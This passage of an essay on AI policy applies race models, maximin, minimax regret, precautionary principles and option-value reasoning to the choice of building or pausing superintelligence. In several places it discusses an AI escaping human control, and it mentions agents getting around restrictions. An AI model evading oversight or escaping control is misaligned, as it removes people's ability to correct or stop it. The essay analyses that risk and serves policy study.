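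The argument that holding back AI is also risky is better than the appeal to ignorance. A world without superintelligence could still suffer a pandemic or a nuclear war that AI might have helped prevent. An unknown outcome is therefore not enough to rule out AI or to recommend it. But the options may not be equally dangerous, and choosing between them requires comparing their risks, which takes the kind of forecast that Cowen says nobody can make.

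Even if AI development can't stand still, there are also options other than simply going ahead. Mowshowitz said that if everyone will have to board some plane eventually, they should work on making planes safer first. Aschenbrenner compared the choice to the pandemic, when some people wanted to lock down forever and others wanted to let the virus spread. He thought the better answer was to develop vaccines as fast as possible. For AI, he proposed a huge research effort on alignment, with independent auditors testing powerful models before release. He agreed with Cowen that America had to stay ahead of China, but he also put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 20 years at about 5%.

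Others think a delay might become permanent. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on heavy investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter". wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk. This is at least the right kind of argument, because it rests on a prediction about what would happen if people waited, which others can check against how investors behave.

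In recent years Cowen has put more weight on competition with rival countries. The Free Press introduces his March 2026 article, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", by saying that the government may be tempted to slow AI down but "our enemies won't". In The Long Game's February 2026 podcast, *AI With a Western Soul*, he said the smartest AIs were very Western and called this arguably the biggest "soft power win" in history.

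Even if a rival's AI would be more dangerous, it may not be best to hurry. Mowshowitz imagines, without endorsing the figures, that everyone has a 50% chance of dying if America builds superintelligence quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it. Suppose the chance is only 5% if both countries pause, and let *p* be the probability that China carries on when America stops. Pausing is then safer if

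0.75 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*) < 0.50,

which is true when *p* is below about 64%. With these figures, America should go ahead if China is almost certain to, and should stop if China is as likely as not to stop too. "Rivals will proceed" is therefore an important premise, and it is a claim about what other governments would do in response, which researchers have tried to model.

### When a state would pause

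*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) summarizes a 2025 model by three RAND Corporation researchers in which two identical states can each develop AI safely or race. If the harm from a misaligned AI would outweigh the advantage of winning the race, each state does best by developing AI safely, provided it trusts the other to do the same. This differs from the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

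Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how large the cost has to be. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe. In their model, each of two states decides once whether to race or pause. If there is no catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and, if the winner takes all, losing is worth 0. A catastrophe costs each state *C*. A state that pauses is slower but has no chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing one.

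Take two equally capable states. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82% in a case where small advantages matter a lot, and racing is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × *C*).

This is less than 0.5 once *C* is above about 1.6, so each state would rather pause if it expects the other to. It is harder to pause when the rival is racing. The state that holds back has only an 18% chance of winning and remains exposed to its rival's mistakes, so it will do this only if *C* is above about 8.9. The formulas give these thresholds for equal states in different conditions:

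| Conditions | *C* needed to pause if the rival pauses | *C* needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, small advantages matter a lot | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, small advantages matter less | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, small advantages matter a lot | 0.8 | 5.9 |

When the winner takes all, *C* is how much worse a catastrophe is than losing, relative to how much better winning is than losing. A government that thought defeat by its rival was nearly as bad as extinction would have a *C* close to zero and would race. One that found defeat tolerable might easily have a *C* above 10. The second row also reverses Cowen's conclusion. If nobody can be confident that a sprint would win the race, sprinting is less tempting, so this kind of ignorance favors a pause.

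A lead makes the stronger state more cautious and the weaker one more reckless. Suppose the winner takes all, small advantages matter a lot, and one state has a 90% chance of winning if both choose the same policy. The stronger state will pause whatever its rival does once *C* is above about 1. The weaker state will keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.7, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up.

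The model may overstate the case for pausing. It assumes that a pause removes all the danger and that somebody still wins safely in the end, so delay does no harm. It leaves out the possibility of an AI winter and deaths from diseases that AI would have cured. It also treats each state as a single decision-maker. *Roundup #88* (Smith, 2026) lists the Trump administration among the main opponents of a slowdown because it fears harm to economic growth, which the model also leaves out.

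Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In his model, two states are already racing for a prize of value *V*, the winner takes nearly all of it, and each must decide whether to deploy its AI before the other does. Suppose deployment costs 1, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each state 100. The payoffs are then

- for deploying first: (0.8 × *V*) − (0.2 × 100) − 1
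- for letting the rival deploy: −(0.2 × 100).

The expected loss of 20 from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. A state will therefore deploy first whenever *V* is above 1.25, although deployment is worth the risk only when *V* is above 26.25. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, deployment would be worth the risk only above about 251, but states would still deploy above 1.25. A larger loss therefore does not deter them, and Tan expects that even a serious accident would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

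The loss cancels out only because Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous AI. Suppose waiting instead led to an AI that was five percentage points safer, perhaps because the rival felt less rushed. The size of the catastrophe would then matter again, because waiting would save an expected 5 and a state would deploy first only if *V* were above 7.5. Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful result largely because, in their model, restraint by both sides makes everyone safer. Tan attributes the difference between his model and RAND's to timing, since the states in RAND's model choose before the race begins and the states in his are already racing.

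The same calculation can also make things worse. If a state thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, deploying first appears to reduce the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points, even if winning the race brings no other benefit. Cowen's fear of a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem follows the same reasoning. It is a reason to hurry only if American developers really are safer, and each side can believe that its own developers are.

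Tan does predict restraint under some conditions. States that would share the prize equally have no reason to deploy first. A state might also hold back if it had to put up a large deposit that it would lose by deploying an AI without a safety certificate, though no deposit could cover human extinction. Reliable inspections could reassure the leading state that its rival was years behind. Near the end of the race, however, a state that learned from inspections that it was about to lose might rush to deploy whatever it had.

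Current politics looks more like Tan's model. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, with little sign of an arms control agreement. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) argues that skeptics and China both need to be "properly scared". Enough fear on both sides would lead to a pause in Roussel and colleagues' model, but in Tan's it would achieve nothing unless it also changed what each state expected its rival to do.

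Those expectations also affect whether Cowen's premise about rivals is true. In the first row of the table, when *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, two states will both race if each expects the other to race, and both pause if each expects the other to pause. A government that refuses to negotiate because it expects its rivals never to stop may therefore be giving them their reason to keep racing.

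## Choosing without probabilities, and the case for precaution

Models of an AI race need a figure for the danger, such as the 15% chance of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues assumed. A government that trusts no such figure still has to decide what to do. Decision theorists have proposed rules for this situation, and the two best known are maximin and minimax regret. Both require a list of possibilities and the value of each option under each one, but not how likely each possibility is.

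### The worst case and the largest regret

Suppose a government can build a superintelligence or hold back. Building is worth 1 if the AI is safe and 0 if it causes a catastrophe. Holding back is worth 0.8 for certain. Officials think the probability of catastrophe is between 1% and 50%, but they have no idea where in that range it lies. The expected value of building is therefore between 0.50 and 0.99.

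Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. Building gives 0.5 in the worst case and holding back gives 0.8, so by this rule the government should hold back.

Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. If the government builds and the true risk is 50%, it gets 0.50 when it could have had 0.8, a regret of 0.30. If it holds back and the true risk is 1%, it gets 0.8 when it could have had 0.99, a regret of 0.19. Holding back has the smaller maximum regret, so it is the better choice under this rule too.

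The two rules disagree if holding back is worth only 0.7:

| Value of holding back | Largest regret from building | Largest regret from holding back | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.19 | Hold back | Hold back |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.29 | Hold back | Build |

The economist Charles Manski worked out the general condition for a medical problem, which Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, set out again. A doctor who doesn't know whether a patient is ill can watch and wait, which is worth 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if not, or give a treatment that is worth *U* either way. Let the probability of illness lie between *a* and *b*. The largest regret from treating is (1 − *a*) − *U*, and the largest regret from waiting is *U* − (1 − *b*). Treatment, the safe option, has the smaller regret if

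(1 − *a*) − *U* < *U* − (1 − *b*), which is the same as (*a* + *b*)/2 > 1 − *U*.

The safe option is therefore better when the midpoint of the range is greater than 1 minus the safe option's value. The government's range of 1% to 50% has a midpoint of 25.5%, so it should hold back if doing so is worth 0.8 (a threshold of 20%), but build if holding back is worth 0.7 (a threshold of 30%).

This also shows that the rules don't really avoid probabilities. In a choice like this one, someone who follows minimax regret acts exactly as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, and someone who follows maximin acts as if it were the top. If the officials lowered the top of their range from 50% to 35%, the midpoint would fall to 18%, and minimax regret would favor building even when holding back is worth 0.8. If they claimed total ignorance, with a range from 0 to 100%, the midpoint would be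 50%, the same figure they would get by treating "extinct" and "not extinct" as equally likely. Anyone who finds that figure arbitrary has reason to be wary too of a rule that leads to the same choice.

Dominitz and Manski think part of the problem is that every possibility is either on the list or off it. They propose giving each one a weight from 0 to 1 for how far it belongs on the list, and multiplying its regrets by that weight. Suppose the officials give a risk of 1% a weight of 1, and their weights fall steadily to 0.5 for a risk of 50%. With holding back worth 0.8, the largest weighted regret from building is 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15. The largest from holding back is still 0.19, so they should now build. Because the weights are not probabilities and need not add up to one, they are easier to state but harder to check. Dominitz and Manski say it is an open question whether real decision makers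 will find them useful.

### When the worst case should decide

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, recommends maximin for AI, which means choosing the policy with the best worst case. He thinks this is justified when a new technology carries a substantial risk of catastrophe that nobody can measure. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for governments to act on. Tokson replies that governments already regulate pandemics and climate change using rough estimates.

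As a general rule, though, maximin is hard to defend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favors the first, which means giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on work by John Rawls, therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

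- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they would reject have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are credible.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two gambles. In the first you get either $100 or a bullet, and in the second either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second is the better choice, because the extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot.

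Superintelligence meets some of these conditions better than others. Extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome. Most people who have studied the threat treat it as credible, although many think it unlikely. It is also easy to accept that we lack reliable probabilities. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *‘We simply do not know’*, asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. But he also says that complete ignorance is rare, and that officials can usually give at least a range. If they know that a risk is between 0.02% and 0.05%, looking only at the worst case would make them far too cautious.

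The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Someone dying of a disease that a superintelligence might cure cares a great deal about whether it is built. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to require that the worst outcome be so bad that no gain could make up for it. A person who thinks this about human extinction meets the condition, however large the benefits of AI might be. But that person would also refuse the gamble if the probabilities were known, so their caution does not depend on the probabilities being unknown.

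*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* helps separate these motives. According to its abstract, people can focus on the worst case because they lack sharp probabilities and choose to treat the odds as unfavorable, or because they think bad scenarios deserve extra weight even when the odds are known. If researchers established that the risk was exactly 15%, building would have an expected value of 0.85. A government that had held back only because the odds were unclear would then prefer building to a guaranteed 0.8, but one that gave extra weight to the worst outcome might still refuse to build.

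Sunstein objects that Gardiner's conditions make the rule almost trivial, because everyone would avoid a catastrophe if they could do so without losing anything they cared about. Real precautions are expensive. A society facing a thousand hazards with unknown odds could spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for a less severe but still terrible hazard with a 90% chance of happening. He recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much people would lose by avoiding it. People can often answer these questions roughly without knowing the odds. For superintelligence, the answer to the first is clear enough, but people like Bostrom disagree about the second with those who think humanity can do well without it. Sunstein still thinks strong protective measures against AI can be reasonable if the odds of catastrophe are unknown and waiting to learn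 more would be imprudent.

### When every option is dangerous

The precautionary principle has many versions, and maximin is one way to make it precise. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a possibly harmful activity. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) doubts that Gardiner's rule captures what people mean by precaution, and suggests that a collection of practices from navigation captures it better.

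Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that strong versions of the principle lead "in no direction at all", because they forbid every step that might cause serious harm, and inaction can also cause serious harm. A government that applied such a principle to superintelligence could not build it, because it might kill everyone. The government could not ban superintelligence either, because people might die of diseases that the AI would have cured or in a war that it would have prevented. Even allowing it under strict rules would be forbidden, because a less careful rival might take the lead.

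Defenders reply that this objection assumes both that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the dangers of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions apply only to severe harm, and in the cases that motivated the principle, such as asbestos, the harms were far from equal. The reply is good for asbestos but less decisive for superintelligence, because both sides can point to severe harms. Bostrom compares the choice to surgery, where the patient who refuses the operation isn't safe either. The reply is stronger for people who think the death of everyone at once, with no future generations, is much worse than the same number of deaths spread over a century.

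Maximin also fails here if every credible possibility counts, because humanity could go extinct with or without superintelligence. Building and holding back then have the same worst case, so the rule gives no reason to choose one over the other. Officials could instead compare the highest credible risk of each, perhaps 50% for building and 5% for holding back, but that would require the estimates they hoped to do without.

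Precautions may also fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Sven Ove Hansson's example of a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate would harm animals that drink the water, and it might save the lake, be unnecessary or make no difference. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. If the chemical is added and the lake dies anyway, the total is −17, so maximin favors leaving the lake alone. But the largest regret from doing nothing is 7, against 5 for adding the chemical, so minimax regret favors adding it. Hansson thinks leaving the lake alone is the precautionary choice, while others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to missed benefits.

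Holding back from superintelligence resembles adding the iron acetate, since it has a cost and a rival might build the AI anyway. Suppose holding back always costs 0.2, and there are three possibilities:

| Possibility | Value of building | Value of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| The AI would be safe | 1 | 0.8 |
| Holding back prevents a catastrophe | 0 | 0.8 |
| A rival causes the catastrophe anyway | 0 | −0.2 |

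The worst case is now 0 for building and −0.2 for holding back, so maximin favors building. The largest regret from building is 0.8, and the largest from holding back is 0.2, so minimax regret favors holding back. Maximin supports holding back only if holding back is sure to work, although people usually think of it as the more cautious rule.

### What an incomplete list leaves out

All of these rules assume that people have listed the possibilities, which they usually haven't. Grant and Quiggin (2012) defend precaution on this basis in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*. They compare an option whose consequences people understand well with one that depends heavily on unknown unknowns. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that includes only the known risks will make the less understood option look better than it is, and precaution corrects for this bias.

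Their model is about an official who has to approve or reject a project. To put invented numbers on it, suppose the project looks worth 8, after subtracting the expected cost of its known hazards. There is also a one in five chance of a hazard nobody has thought of, which would cost 100. A study costing 1 would reveal it. The official could do three things:

- Approving at once is really worth 8 − (0.2 × 100) = −12.
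- Rejecting is worth 0.
- Doing the study, and approving only if it finds nothing, is worth (0.8 × 8) − 1 = 5.4.

An official who trusts her own list will approve at once, without ordering the study, because she can't think of anything it might find. She can't calculate the −12 either. But she may remember earlier projects that went wrong because of something everyone had overlooked, and Grant and Quiggin think this gives her good reason to expect another such oversight. They compare a precautionary rule to advice from someone who can see the whole problem.

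The strong form of their rule excludes every option open to unpleasant surprises if a secure option exists. This is better than approving blindly, but it rules out even the study, because the study might waste money. They therefore propose a modified form that allows an option open to surprises if a fallback limits the loss. They prove that the modified form does better than the strong one if an unpleasant surprise is less likely than not.

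The difference matters for superintelligence because losing control means losing the fallback. A company that can still switch an AI off can test it, discover a problem and stop. The modified rule could allow this kind of work while ruling out systems that people might be unable to stop. But it also requires a secure option, and it is not obvious that one exists. Quiggin (2013), in *Carbon Pricing and the Precautionary Principle*, addresses the same difficulty with climate change. He says the relevant status quo is the choice that is free of surprises, and that business as usual is not. He argues that the cost of cutting emissions is fairly well understood, while the climate's response is not, so the cautious option is to stabilize the climate. For AI, the consequences of holding back are harder to foresee. For example, a worldwide ban might need surveillance that somebody would later abuse.

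Grant and Quiggin also use their model to explain why the burden of proof matters. If a regulator approves projects by default, a developer has no reason to look for hidden hazards, because a study costs money and can only lead to rejection. If the regulator rejects any project without a study, the developer has to do one to have a chance of approval. An AI company likewise has no reason to look for hazards if it expects permission to release its models unless someone else proves they are dangerous. This is a good argument for requiring safety evidence, and it doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is. But it works only if a study could reveal the danger, which is doubtful for behavior that appears only once nobody can correct the AI.

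### Dominitz and Manski's residual state

Dominitz and Manski include unforeseen possibilities in the calculation. To the list of foreseen possibilities, or "states", they add a single unlabeled "residual state" that stands for everything nobody has thought of, and they give it a weight, as they do the others. Nobody can say how good each option would be in that state, but people may be able to set limits on how much better one option would be than the other.

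Suppose the government has added up the weighted values of the foreseen states, and building is ahead by 2. The residual state has a weight of 0.5. If the officials believe that holding back would be better by between 5 and 20 whenever something unforeseen happens, the residual state adds between

0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and 0.5 × 20 = 10

in favor of holding back. Even the lower figure is more than 2, so the government should hold back. But if the difference could be anything from −10 to 20, where a negative number means that building is better, the residual state adds between −5 and 10. The lead of 2 falls inside that range. Building might be better overall or worse, and the weighted sum does not rank the options.

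Minimax regret can still rank them. Suppose building's lead of 2 comes from two foreseen states. In one the AI is safe, and building is better by a weighted 6, and in the other it is not, and building is worse by a weighted 4. If the residual difference runs from −10 to 20, the largest weighted regret from building is 10, which comes from an unforeseen disaster. The largest from holding back is 6, so the government should hold back. The verdicts for other ranges are:

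| How much better holding back is in the residual state | Weighted sum | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20 | Hold back | Hold back |
| 3 to 20 | No ranking | Hold back |
| −10 to 20 | No ranking | Hold back |
| −20 to 10 | No ranking | Build |
| −10 to 3 | Build | Build |

The foreseen states and the weight are the same in every row, so any change in the answer comes from which option the surprises favor and by how much. The weighted sum requires very strong assumptions about the surprises. In the second row, every surprise favors holding back, but the mildest adds only 1.5, which isn't enough to overcome building's lead. For this method to settle the matter, the officials would have to say that even the mildest surprise favors holding back by at least 4. Hardly anyone could say that about superintelligence, because an unforeseen outcome might be wonderful. Minimax regret gives an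 answer more easily, but only by comparing the most extreme surprises on each side.

The ranking also depends on the weight. If it were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the range from 5 to 20 would add only between 1 and 4, and the weighted sum would no longer rank the options. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it difficult to choose a weight for a state they can't describe. Their method makes explicit what a precautionary argument has to assume, but its users have to supply the assumption. Someone with no idea whether surprises would be good or bad can't use it to argue for caution. Their position is close to what philosophers call cluelessness.

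### Which way the surprises would run

Grant and Quiggin base their expectation of unpleasant surprises on experience, but experience of new technology is mixed. Asbestos turned out far worse than its first users expected. However, advocates of precaution once used nuclear power and genetically modified crops as leading examples, and Sunstein says both now look badly out of date. Grant and Quiggin's *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* (2012) describes a case where surprises are mostly good. Scientists can't predict what basic research will discover, so a funder who counted only predictable benefits would always choose a development project with known results. The paper shows that it can be sensible to fund the research even at a loss on paper, up to a fixed limit, if unexpected discoveries are worth more than that limit on average. The reasoning that supports precaution about chemicals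 can therefore also support taking risks in science.

Grant and Quiggin assume that discoveries never make things worse, which is reasonable mainly because people can ignore the ones they don't like. Doctors kept using penicillin, for example, while many countries banned asbestos. After losing control of a superintelligence, people could no longer choose which surprises to keep, so the same boldness would be harder to justify, even though a superintelligence could produce more discoveries than all the scientists who ever lived. This loss of choice seems to be the best reason for expecting surprises to be worse after a loss of control than before it, and it applies even if the AI isn't hostile to people.

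An AI would also choose its unexpected methods to serve its goals, as Deep Blue chooses unexpected moves to win at chess. If an escaped AI's goals left people out, it would have no reason to avoid methods that hurt them. If its goals included human welfare, its unexpected methods would tend to be good for people, perhaps far better than anything they could have planned. Whether the surprises would be good or bad therefore depends on what the AI's goals would be, the same disputed question on which the rest of the argument depends, and an AI that had fought its way out of human control would be more likely to have bad goals.

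Tokson looks for evidence in how other species fared when a more capable one arrived. He reports that since humans came to dominate the Earth's ecosystems, other species have gone extinct at between 100 and 1,000 times the earlier rate, and that invasive animals have often wiped out native ones. None of those species could have foreseen guns or farmland, but the comparison suggests that a powerful newcomer's side effects are mostly bad for those already there. However, rats and pigeons have benefited from human cities, and an AI partly learns its values from people, whereas humans did not learn theirs from the species they displaced.

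There are also reasons to expect good surprises. Whether a surprise is good depends partly on what people already expect. For someone who thinks that losing control almost certainly means death, nearly any surprise would be an improvement, since only outcomes worse than death would be worse than expected. Most surprises would be bad for someone who expects an escaped AI to be a harmless research assistant. Writers on AI risk have spent years thinking up disasters, so the unforeseen possibilities might be milder than the foreseen ones. This is a reason for someone who is nearly certain of extinction to be less certain, but it is a weak reason to risk losing control, because a future that is better than extinction can still be much worse than holding back.

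More experience with today's AI may not settle the matter. In an earlier paper, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Dominitz and Manski discuss surveys in which many people refuse to answer. Interviewing more people doesn't help if the same share refuses, because the answers still come only from people willing to give them. Researchers often assume that those who refuse resemble those who answer, and Dominitz and Manski criticize them for treating this assumption as knowledge. Similarly, if AI systems that people can still switch off keep turning out better than expected, that is little evidence about a system people can't switch off, unless both behave alike.

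These arguments make it more likely than not that surprises after a loss of control would be bad, mainly because people could no longer reject the bad ones. But a government that decides to build might keep control, and then the surprises might be mostly good. Suppose that in the residual state holding back is better by 20 if people lose control and worse by 10 if they keep it. If *x* is the chance that they lose control when something unforeseen happens, the residual state outweighs building's lead of 2 when

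0.5 × (20 × *x* − 10 × (1 − *x*)) > 2,

which is true if *x* is above about 47%. A government that thought it had a good chance of keeping control could accept everything said here about the aftermath of losing it and still decide to build. It would have to defend that estimate, though, and it could not do so by saying that nobody knows.

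## Waiting for information before a step that cannot be undone

A government that doesn't know whether it could keep control of a superintelligence could try to find out before deciding whether to build one. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed this kind of choice in a 1974 paper on preserving the natural environment, and Claude Henry independently reached much the same result that year.

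Suppose a company wants to dam a wild canyon. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company should build the dam if its estimated average value is higher than the canyon's. Arrow and Fisher showed that this makes the dam look too good if people will later learn more about what the canyon is worth. If the company leaves the canyon alone this year, it can still flood it next year, but nobody can get the canyon back once it is under water. Waiting lets the company act on what people learn, and economists call the value of being able to do so quasi-option value. It exists even for a planner who has no dislike of risk and follows expected value. The usual calculation leaves it out because it compares building now with never building, and doesn't include the option of waiting and then deciding.

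### A worked example

Suppose building a superintelligence is worth 50 if it is safe and −100 if it causes a catastrophe, and never building one is worth 0. If the chance of catastrophe is 30%, building now is worth

(0.7 × 50) − (0.3 × 100) = 5.

That is better than never building. But suppose the government could wait a few years, which would lower the benefit of a safe AI to 45. If research revealed the truth in that time, the government would build only a safe AI, and waiting would be worth 0.7 × 45 = 31.5. If research revealed nothing, the government would face the same gamble with a smaller benefit, worth 31.5 − 30 = 1.5. Waiting is therefore much better than building now if research reveals the truth, and slightly worse if it reveals nothing.

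Most research falls somewhere in between. Suppose a test catches a share *d* of the AIs that would cause a catastrophe and never gives a false alarm. Waiting is then worth

(0.7 × 45) − (0.3 × (1 − *d*) × 100) = 1.5 + 30*d*,

which is more than 5 once *d* is above about 12%. A test that caught only one dangerous AI in eight would justify the wait. False alarms make this harder. If the test also rejected a fifth of safe AIs, the government would lose 6.3 in missed benefits, and *d* would have to be above about 33%.

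Waiting has an advantage because the catastrophe is permanent. If people could switch off a bad AI after losing only 10, building now would be worth 35 − 3 = 32, slightly more than waiting for a perfect test. The same reasoning can also justify keeping a project that people would reject under an ordinary analysis. At a 40% risk, building now is worth −10, but waiting for a perfect test is worth 27.

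People can also use the time to make the AI safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build it. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, so he is describing choices that he helps to make. If waiting provides no test but lowers the risk to *r*, it is worth

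45 × (1 − *r*) − 100 × *r* = 45 − 145*r*,

which is more than 5 if *r* is below about 27.6%. Lowering the risk by two and a half percentage points would be enough.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, distinguishes between progress in making AI safe, the ability to evaluate its risks, and the ability to hold back its development in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). In the example, holding back is valuable only if researchers use the time to make progress on safety or to evaluate the risk.

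### When better information is a reason to relax

In 2000 the economists Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed that expecting better information doesn't always favor caution. They considered choices about how much of something to do, such as how much to pollute when the pollution builds up and nobody yet knows how harmful it is. If scientists will soon find out, people have a reason to pollute less now, because that leaves them more room to respond to bad news. But they also have a reason to pollute more now, because knowing how harmful the pollution is will let them protect themselves better later.

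Which reason is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Let *A* measure how much they dislike risk, and let *P*, which economists call prudence, measure how much an uncertain future makes them save. The prospect of better information justifies more caution now only if

*P* > 2*A*.

In a standard model, *A* is γ/*c* and *P* is (γ + 1)/*c*, where *c* is consumption and γ is a fixed number that is higher for people who dislike risk more. The condition then becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. Economists often assume that γ is about 2, in which case people who expect to learn more should take more risk today. If they cannot remove the pollution later, the case for caution is stronger, but not always strong enough to outweigh the reason to take more risk.

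Launching a superintelligence that nobody could stop is closer to flooding the canyon, because it cannot be tried on a small scale first. Gollier and his colleagues' result is more relevant to earlier systems. A company that expects a good safety test next year might reasonably train a larger model this year, since the test could find any problem before the model is released. That is reasonable only if the company is right that it can still stop this year's model.

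### Learning by waiting and learning by using

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how fast an economy should adopt a technology like AI while its harms are unknown. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and a sector that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

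To see how this works, suppose there is a 30% chance that a disaster is coming and that, if so, it would take ten years on average to appear. After ten years without one, the chance that it is still coming falls to about 14%. A sector should adopt the technology when the yearly gain is greater than the chance of a disaster that year, times the chance of being unable to switch back, times the loss. If the chance of being stuck is one half, adoption makes sense at first only where the loss would be less than 67 times the yearly gain:

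0.30 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.015, and 1/0.015 ≈ 67.

After ten years without a disaster, the limit rises to about 147 times. The safest sectors should therefore go first, and more dangerous ones should follow as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best path usually starts slowly and speeds up only once people are fairly sure there will be no disaster.

They also find that when the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly. A more powerful technology does more harm if it goes wrong, and if its benefits will keep growing for a very long time, starting a little later loses only a small part of them. This weakens the common argument for hurrying because AI's benefits are so large. Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly if they did not bear all the damage. A social media company, for example, might profit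 from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy.

In this model, people learn about the danger just by waiting, however little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the conclusion can reverse if harms come to light only through use. Suppose that in each of two periods AI brings a benefit of 1, that it would also do 3 of damage if it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. If the chance of harm is 40%, using AI everywhere in the first period is worth 1 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.2. But it also reveals whether AI is harmful, so people can stop in time if it is. The total is then

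−0.2 + (0.9 × 0.6 × 1) = 0.34,

and adopting AI is worthwhile even though people should expect to lose by it at first.

If they cannot stop, the second period repeats the same gamble and the total is −0.38. Even then, Gans finds that some early adoption can be worthwhile. If the chance of harm is 34% and the other figures stay the same, the best plan is to adopt AI in about half the economy and expand if nothing goes wrong.

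Gans is right that people learn some things about a technology only by using it. Developers would know much less about how AI agents get around restrictions if they had never built any, and a complete halt would end that kind of learning. But people cannot try out a superintelligence in part, and they might learn the goals of one that escaped only after it was too late to act on them, which is why Irving fears that the answers will come too late. Ten years without a disaster would also be little reassurance if nobody had built a superintelligence in that time. These points favor learning from systems that people can still stop and holding off on the first one that they might not be able to stop, as does Grant and Quiggin's modified rule.

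It is hard to know when the irreversible step is near. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares developers who plan to stop just in time to a driver heading for a cliff. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may work less well than expected.

### If the wait never ends

The household in Acemoglu and Lensman's model lives forever, so the model omits the deaths that would occur while society waits, which Bostrom emphasizes. At the death rate he uses, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many people now alive as would die because of the delay. The required reduction would be smaller if superintelligence would not have prevented every death.

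Waiting is also valuable only if people can still build later, which wolajacy doubts. In the worked example, suppose waiting has a chance *w* of becoming permanent. With a perfect test, it is still better than building now if

31.5 × (1 − *w*) > 5,

or if *w* is below about 84%. With a test that catches only a fifth of dangerous AIs, *w* has to be below 33%. The fear of a permanent halt is therefore a better argument against waiting if safety research is likely to achieve little.

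Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a permanent halt is unlikely. She compares people who worry about it to someone on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is so valuable, people probably won't forget about it. wolajacy expects computer chips to keep improving slowly even after a pause. This also suggests a long delay rather than a permanent one, because cheaper chips would eventually let people restart with less money. But many people alive today would die before a delay of several decades ended.

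Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries more about halting AI and then resuming in a worse position. He prefers "pacing", which means speeding up or slowing down according to how well institutions are coping, but admits that nobody has yet worked out what this would involve. All these arguments also assume that nobody else builds the AI in the meantime. Cowen denies this, saying that there is no standing still.

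### Six weeks or three days

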